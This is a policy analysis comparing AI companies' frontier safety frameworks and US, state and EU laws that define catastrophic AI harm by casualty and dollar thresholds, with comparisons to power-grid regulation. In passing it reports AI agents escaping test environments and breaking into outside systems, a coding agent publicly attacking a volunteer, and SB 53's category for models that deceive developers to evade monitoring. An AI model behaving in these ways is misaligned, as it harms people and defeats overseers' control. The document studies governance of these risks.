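Such secrecy was normal. Mabee (2020), a critic of grid regulation, told FERC that it and NERC had withheld the names of almost 1,500 violators since 2010, and that freedom-of-information requests had uncovered fewer than ten. Utility Dive reported in 2019 that the two bodies were considering naming violators, but in 2020 they decided to keep penalty filings on these standards entirely confidential, because details of a weakness could help an attacker. Outsiders can therefore read the criteria but cannot find out which utilities have violated them.

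## How AI companies define severe and large-scale harm

AI companies still assess themselves, as utilities did under NERC's first security standards. Each company writes its own definition of severe harm, decides which model capabilities could lead to it, and judges whether its models have reached them. Among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, only OpenAI defines the harm numerically, and it gives very different numbers in two documents.

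### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy, defines severe harm in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, figures that follow California law. OpenAI's own policy is also in force. The company says only that this policy may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects its evolving practices.

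On the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions," the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at 2,000 victims or $200 billion, which is 40 times the number of deaths and 200 times the financial loss in the Governance Framework. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would count as severe under the Governance Framework but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

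The Preparedness Framework also counts grave injuries together with deaths, and it does not specify whether the harm must come from one event. The Governance Framework's 50-death figure covers only deaths in a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and gravely injured 3,000 would meet the Preparedness Framework's definition but not the 50-death figure, although its cost might exceed $1 billion.

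The forty-fold difference in severity barely changes which models count as dangerous. The Governance Framework's three tiers describe what a model can do, not how much harm would follow. Its Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's top threshold, Critical, almost word for word, and its Tier 2 closely follows the next threshold down, High. The biological and chemical tiers match in the same way. OpenAI evidently did not derive these thresholds from either amount of harm, since the same skills can hardly be the minimum needed to kill both 50 people and several thousand.

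### Severity without a number

Google uses the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" for most kinds of misuse. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, for example, when it helps attackers enough to cause such harm. The April 2026 edition added a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm." It also added a glossary, but Google defines neither "severe" nor "significant" there and gives no number of deaths or dollars.

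In both tiers, Google's staff must assess the remaining risk before an external release, but only a model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. If a model could help someone kill 200 people with a chemical weapon, an outsider could not tell whether Google would require a safety case. By contrast, ENTSO-E's blackout scale sets the border between levels 1 and 2 at 10 percent of load.

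Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works out scenarios that could lead to each. It then tests whether a model would contribute substantially to any scenario. Meta argues that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than model capabilities, so thresholds based on outcomes should last longer.

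Meta begins with harm but does not quantify it. All three of its cyber outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss." Meta also requires a catastrophic outcome to be devastating and potentially irreversible, yet one of its scenarios includes the theft of a single company's critical intellectual property, which could ruin that company without being a catastrophe for anyone else.

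Anthropic deliberately leaves legal thresholds out of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and covers them in separate compliance documents. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Its clearest benchmark, in a footnote about new chemical and biological weapons, is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, so that is roughly a thousand times OpenAI's "thousands." The benchmark doesn't cover known weapons, for which the standard is only "serious potential for catastrophic damages."

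Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without a formal threshold or required safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the entry, so accounts that say Anthropic removed a cyber category are partly right. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and that other documents cover the rest. Still, a model could reach OpenAI's highest cyber threshold without its cyber capabilities crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

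### Numbers for tests

Companies are more willing to put numbers on test results. Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges, in which it must break into a single weakly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and runs harder tests. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so a model that solves a challenge on 13 percent of its attempts reaches the 75 percent limit.

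The more concrete tests still depend on undefined terms such as "widespread" and "significant". Meta, for example, rates a model high-risk if it can exploit a critical vulnerability in popular software, and defines a vulnerability as critical if exploiting it could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta also gives example figures for safeguards. On one test of dangerous biology requests, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could therefore answer three in five of these adversarial requests unsafely and still meet the 40 percent criterion, though Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater.

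Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also fairly precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 described the doubling as compressing two years of progress into one. That could mean doubling either the progress itself or researchers' productivity, which is a much weaker condition. Anthropic (2026) explained in its notes on version 3.1 that it meant the progress. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective training compute by nine each year, the threshold is an 81-fold increase in one year (nine times nine). Power grid planners made a similar mistake when they interpreted the standard of one day in ten years as 24 hours in ten years.

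### Likelihood and the point of comparison

None of the four companies states what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI says in its Governance Framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of its risk categories, but it sets no limit on either.

Google's phrase "expected harm" combines likelihood and severity, but it is unclear whether "severe scale" describes the attack or the expected harm. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The additional expected harm is one death a year. The model may have reached the critical level under the first reading, but it is far below that level under the second.

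The companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI would therefore count all the help with these weapons that a 2023 chatbot could already give, but Anthropic would not.

Meta moved closer to Google in 2026, when it began counting help that rival models already give. It now requires only a substantial contribution, compared with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may treat the added risk as low if other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards.

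### Who decides

In each company, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company.

| Framework | Amount of harm | Limit on likelihood | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | None | OpenAI, with outside experts where it sees fit |
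| Google | "Severe scale" | None | An internal governance function |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic," in one case compared to COVID-19 | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | None | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

Anthropic comes closest to an outside check. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. At least one external reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review at other times.

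These reviewers can disagree in public but cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, whereas a grid regulator could penalize a utility. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for such reviews.

### Why companies prefer judgment

OpenAI's main argument for using judgment instead of fixed numbers is that test results are weaker evidence than they seem. Better tools and prompting can reveal abilities that a test missed, so OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound. A high score does not prove that the model has a dangerous capability, though a low score can help rule one out. OpenAI therefore makes a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert testing and outside evaluations.

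Anthropic had similar trouble in February 2026. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Its current policy asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of fixing the tests in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

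These are good reasons not to rely on a single test score, and they explain why nobody sets a limit on likelihood. They are much weaker reasons for not stating an amount of harm. A company can decide whether 100 or 10,000 deaths should count as severe without measuring anything, and OpenAI stated such a number in a footnote. But stating a number has little effect by itself, because someone still has to work out which capabilities make that amount of harm likely. When OpenAI changed its definition of severe harm, its thresholds stayed almost the same.

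Competition is another reason for flexibility. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. The argument is serious, but it also lets a company relax its safeguards based on its beliefs about rivals. In 2026, Meta also loosened its response to a Critical rating, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations."

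### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. The scale ran from 0 percent for a criterion the company never mentioned to 100 percent for one it met to the highest standard. Two researchers scored the companies first, and two others reviewed every score.

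The median overall score was 18 percent. One group of criteria, risk analysis and evaluation, includes whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |

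No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10 percent on that criterion. OpenAI scored 10 percent because its Preparedness Framework gave numbers, though no probability. Companies scored almost zero on explaining how they set a tolerance or whether they asked the public. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not specify a tolerance for losing control of an AI system.

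The researchers chose the scoring criteria and weights themselves. They checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are also out of date for three of the four companies, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced the versions that the researchers scored. Meta's new figures for refusing dangerous requests would probably raise its score, since none of the twelve frameworks had measurable limits of that kind. Google still does not define "severe," so its low score for tolerance would probably stand.

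Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then have trouble noticing if it later accepts more risk. The history of xAI's framework supports this argument. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests, which outsiders could see only because the draft had included numbers.

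### Declaring a threshold crossed

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. To reach that level, it had to be able either to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

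According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working attacks on them. *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, notes that a skilled researcher can need weeks to find one such flaw in a well-maintained browser and just as long to turn it into a complete attack. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

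This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not establish whether the model met the written definition. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence or relied on the part of the definition about new kinds of attack. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence when it could not rule that out. The rating did not require an estimate of deaths or dollars. A NERC auditor has to make far fewer choices to determine whether a power plant exceeds 1,500 megawatts.

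The rating brought stricter requirements. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The 2025 framework did not yet contain a standard for those safeguards and required OpenAI to halt development until it had written one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its release because it had triggered safety protocols. By September 4, selected organizations had access to a version limited to defensive work, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS (2026). OpenAI planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders.

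OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it, and set the standard for the safeguards that followed. In this case it chose the stricter rating. If its leaders had read "many" more narrowly and found no other reason for the Critical rating, Astra would have stayed at High, and the framework would not have required a halt.

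## Laws that put numbers on AI catastrophes and incidents

Most AI companies describe severe harm in words, but lawmakers in California and New York have defined it by casualties and financial losses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the figures at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The same figures have since appeared in a bill in Congress, in OpenAI's compliance policy, and in a draft law that Anthropic has promoted in Washington. The draft law would use them to limit the government's power to block a model.

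### California's definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

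- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count together, and the total must exceed 50. An attack that kills one person and seriously injures 50 is therefore over the threshold.

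The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up across incidents. If criminals used a model for 40 separate thefts of $50 million each, they would steal $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no provision for adding related events together. NERC's drafting team closed a similar gap in the 75-megawatt cap when it ruled that the cap covers all the load a utility plans to cut, whoever owns it.

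The human oversight condition probably leaves out more. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. The weapons clause doesn't mention cyberattacks, and the clause that does applies only if no human is meaningfully in charge. Yet whether a model helps human attackers is a large part of what companies test for. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, repeats California's figures but adds a cyber category to the list of weapons, which would cover at least some of these attacks.

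The financial threshold counts property, tangible or intangible, rather than economic loss in general. A long blackout could cost billions in lost business while destroying little property, and a court would have to decide how much of that loss qualifies.

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. It excludes information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model the law regulates). A model's output is therefore excluded if a textbook already gives substantially similar information, but not if only a rival chatbot does, because the chatbot is itself a foundation model. This baseline is similar to Google's, which is a world without generative AI.

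The law's only limit on likelihood is that a risk must be "foreseeable and material." It sets no probability threshold, so one developer could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 60 people as material while another dismissed it.

### Where the figures came from

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set a lower damage threshold. It covered "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage, but did not define how many casualties counted as "mass." Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing such harm and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

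SB 53 doubled the dollar threshold and specified a number of casualties, which changed late in the process. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but the enacted law lowered the casualty number to 50.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with a threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

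| Text | Casualties | Money | What the figures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties," no number | $500 million | Trigger a duty to take reasonable care |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 deaths | $1 billion | Define the risks developers must explain |
| SB 53, enacted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | Define the risks developers must explain |
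| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | Bar the release of models with an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | Define the risks developers must explain |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | Limit when the government can block a model |

None of these texts includes a calculation behind its figures, and lawmakers seem mostly to have adapted them from one another. The origins of the grid's 1,500-megawatt and 75-megawatt thresholds are easier to see. An engineering study can't determine how many deaths are catastrophic, but legislators could still have based their figures on, for example, how many casualties a city's hospitals can treat at once or how large a loss insurers can cover.

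Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 probably changed little in practice, because SB 53 does not require anyone to estimate casualties.

### Duties, reports and penalties

The figures in SB 53 define a subject that developers must write about. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European Union's threshold, and the count includes any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The Assembly's analysts noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these plans. A company can therefore set a capability threshold that most experts would consider far too high and still comply, as long as it publishes the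 threshold and keeps to it.

The California Legislature knew that the revenue test leaves a gap. It wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The figures matter even less for incident reports. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident," and only one, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, depends on the 50 people or the $1 billion. Developers must also report even a single death or bodily injury that results from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model. The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater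 catastrophic risk.

It is sensible to have a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for catastrophe, and the American grid also has both. A utility must alert the government after an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts, while the top category on NERC's scale begins at 10,000 megawatts.

Under California's *SB 53*, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly. *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law and lets the Attorney General enforce civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the main duties. NERC's maximum penalty is higher and accrues daily.

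SB 53 has no equivalent of the regional auditors who inspect utilities. The state learns about incidents from developers or from employees, whom the law protects if they report certain dangers.

New York's version is stricter on timing, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature first passed. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

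Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' shared approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Many advocacy groups think transparency is no longer enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws.

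California has since moved in the coalition's direction. After a summer in which AI agents escaped test environments and broke into outside systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting recommendations, published on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Two laws Newsom signed this year, SB 813 and AB 1405, lay some of the groundwork by creating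 a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors.

The announcement gives no harm figure for any of these powers. If officials ever have to decide whether an emergency justifies a shutdown, the 50-person definition will be the closest available number, although legislators wrote it for a disclosure law.

### The same figures as a limit on government

Anthropic has already proposed using the number that way. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been pitching to Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how a blocking order would work. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them if this did not affect their independence.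 An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to the department, which would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide whether to stop the release.

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that the threat was "imminent" and that only blocking the model could prevent the catastrophe. States could not enforce tougher safety laws.

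In California, a developer whose risk is below the figures has less to write about. Under Anthropic's draft, the federal government could not block a model whose risk is below the figures. A California developer that overestimates a risk therefore writes a few unnecessary pages, while a judge who underestimates one under the draft would allow a dangerous model to be released.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives usable instructions for making an anthrax weapon, and experts think an attack would kill or seriously injure between 20 and 200 people. A careful developer in California would cover this risk in its framework. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that casualties would exceed 50 and that the attack was imminent, probably before anyone had identified an attacker.

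Anthropic's approach has a precedent on the grid, where utilities wanted to be certain that regulators could not go below the 1,500-megawatt line. Blocking a model could cost a company billions, so there is a reasonable case for a stated threshold and a judge to protect developers from officials acting on a hunch or a grudge. But a plant's capacity is on record, while the number of people an unreleased model will help kill has to be forecast. A fixed threshold therefore gives far less certainty for models, because the parties can argue indefinitely about which side of it a model falls on.

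The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the test for intervention an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would leave people less safe than if legislators did nothing. Nathan Calvin, Nat Purser and Nate Soares, who work on AI policy or safety, warned that it would weaken existing safeguards and limit federal oversight. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft took its thresholds directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for harm, and that the government could still use its other tools. He also acknowledged that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

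Cimino's appeal to California law is the weakest part of this defense, since California's figures determine only what developers must disclose. His point about other tools is hard to reconcile with the clause that stops other agencies from suspending a model. Liability would survive, but courts award damages after people have been hurt. Mowshowitz's claim that the bill is worse than nothing depends heavily on the override of state laws. Without a federal law, California could adopt the shutdown power it is now considering. If Anthropic's draft became law, the state might not be able to use that power against a model below the federal threshold.

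Some proposals in Congress would put more of the burden on developers. In September, senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That draft would also let the government block unsafe models, though it too would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

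### A proposed hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would replace the single cutoff with a series of tiers. Its main criticism is that AI has no common standard of measurement, so a handful of developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models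 and facilities, as examiners already do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks in military AI could face civil penalties.

The proposal sets no numbers, and only one of its two models for the scale uses numerical cutoffs. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, with cutoffs calculated from the radiation dose that people nearby would receive if the material escaped. These categories resemble grid thresholds because an inspector can weigh the material and look up the category. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, and experts assign a germ to one by judging how easily it spreads, how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists.

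Setting risk levels for AI is more like setting them for biosafety than for plutonium. No known formula converts a test score into casualties the way a dose calculation converts grams of plutonium into a radiation dose, so the agencies would probably have to rely on expert judgment, at least at first. That would still improve on the current arrangement, because the experts would not work for the company whose model they were grading, and every company would face the same levels.

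Six months looks optimistic. FERC and NERC took more than six years to settle the exception to the N-1 criterion, though they had better data and only one footnote was in dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a related objection to an earlier proposal for federal rules. It argued that the methods for evaluating models and the assessors to apply them did not yet exist, and that the proposal left the government's AI standards center to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. If Congress overrode state laws before the methods were ready, the country could spend years with neither state nor federal rules in operation. The hazard-scale paper does not propose to override state laws, so a missed deadline would do less damage.

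In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a narrower scale that rates jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The rating depends on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A shared rating could help companies compare weaknesses, but it does not measure how much harm follows when someone exploits one.

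British lawmakers are at an earlier stage. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the country's approach, starting with defining the harms and acceptable risks. Other gaps include mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

### Incident reporting in the European Union

European rules do without casualty figures altogether. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the act, turns this into deadlines:

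| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects a causal link. The developer reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the act's rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

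A single death is enough to require a report, and this is the only numerical threshold in the table. The other categories depend on the word "serious," which the table does not quantify. METR's (2025) sample policy for companies that want to follow the Code also gives no figure, describing systemic risks as those that could cause "large-scale harm" to public health, safety and so on.

If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, and the developer suspected a causal link, the developer would have ten days to report the death under European rules. Under California's SB 53, the death would not normally be a critical safety incident, because no one would have lost control of the model.

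The infrastructure category is oddly narrow. Power returned in less than a day after the Iberian blackout of April 2025, so a similar blackout caused by AI might not count as "irreversible" on a literal reading, even though it would reach the highest level on ENTSO-E's scale. The developer would still have to report any deaths, but it would have ten days to do so instead of two.

### Harms that the scales miss

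Gomez and colleagues tested how well criteria like these detect incidents. They built an eight-step procedure from AI laws and from the rules of other fields, such as public health and finance. The steps include checking whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm was on a five-level scale, and whether it crossed borders. The outcome is to escalate the incident to international coordination, send an alert, or discard it. When they applied the procedure to ten documented incidents, the result was escalation for five, an alert for two and a discard for three.

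The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-backed attackers used Anthropic's coding agent. It worked much less well for manipulation and psychological harm. At one point, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. The researchers estimated that a single image might score 2 or 3 on the scale. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single event marked the start of the harm. Neither case reached Level 4, "severe," in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no method for combining those scores.

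Both cases were still escalated because the procedure groups related incidents and judges them together. The researchers report this as a success for grouping. It also suggests that the final step depended on the assessors' judgment, since the written level descriptions did not produce the score.

Gomez and colleagues' procedure immediately escalates any loss of a developer's control, regardless of how severe the harm is. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. Among the laws they examined, only SB 53's rule on deceptive models comes close. Someone still has to recognize a loss of control when it happens, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating it. In one of the ten incidents, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected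 its contribution to a software project. Nobody has identified the operator or the model, and the procedure produced only an alert.

The researchers criticize Europe's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" because developers have no measure of seriousness to apply. They consider California's figures clear but object that they exclude a wide range of harms. For example, a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both the casualty and the property thresholds.

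They prefer the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or losses above €100,000. Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. These rules resemble ENTSO-E's blackout scale much more than SB 53. They work partly because a bank can count its own clients and time its own outages, just as a utility can measure lost load. An AI developer may see a dangerous conversation without ever learning what the user did next, and the police or hospital that sees the injury may never learn that a model was involved.

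For continuous harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's risk factors overlap with Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential," which covers conversations that may weaken a user's judgment, but the two differ, so their results cannot yet be added together. The study covers only ten incidents, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

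## A $100 billion cyberattack on the US grid, converted into blackout terms

A blackout is easier to measure than most harms an AI model might cause, so a grid attack is a good case for converting a dollar threshold into physical terms.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest grid cyberattack on record.

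A cyberattack in Ukraine in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, roughly 12,000 times as many. Ball (2025) told a House committee, in testimony on threats to the American grid, that nobody had yet attributed any loss of load in the United States to a cyberattack.

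### Why $100 billion makes a poor trigger

A harm scenario is useful for setting a capability threshold if it points to an ability that evaluators can test for. GovAI examined two routes to a blackout of this size and found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint seems to be organizational, since attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Testing a model for one hacking skill would therefore reveal little about whether it had made the scenario feasible.

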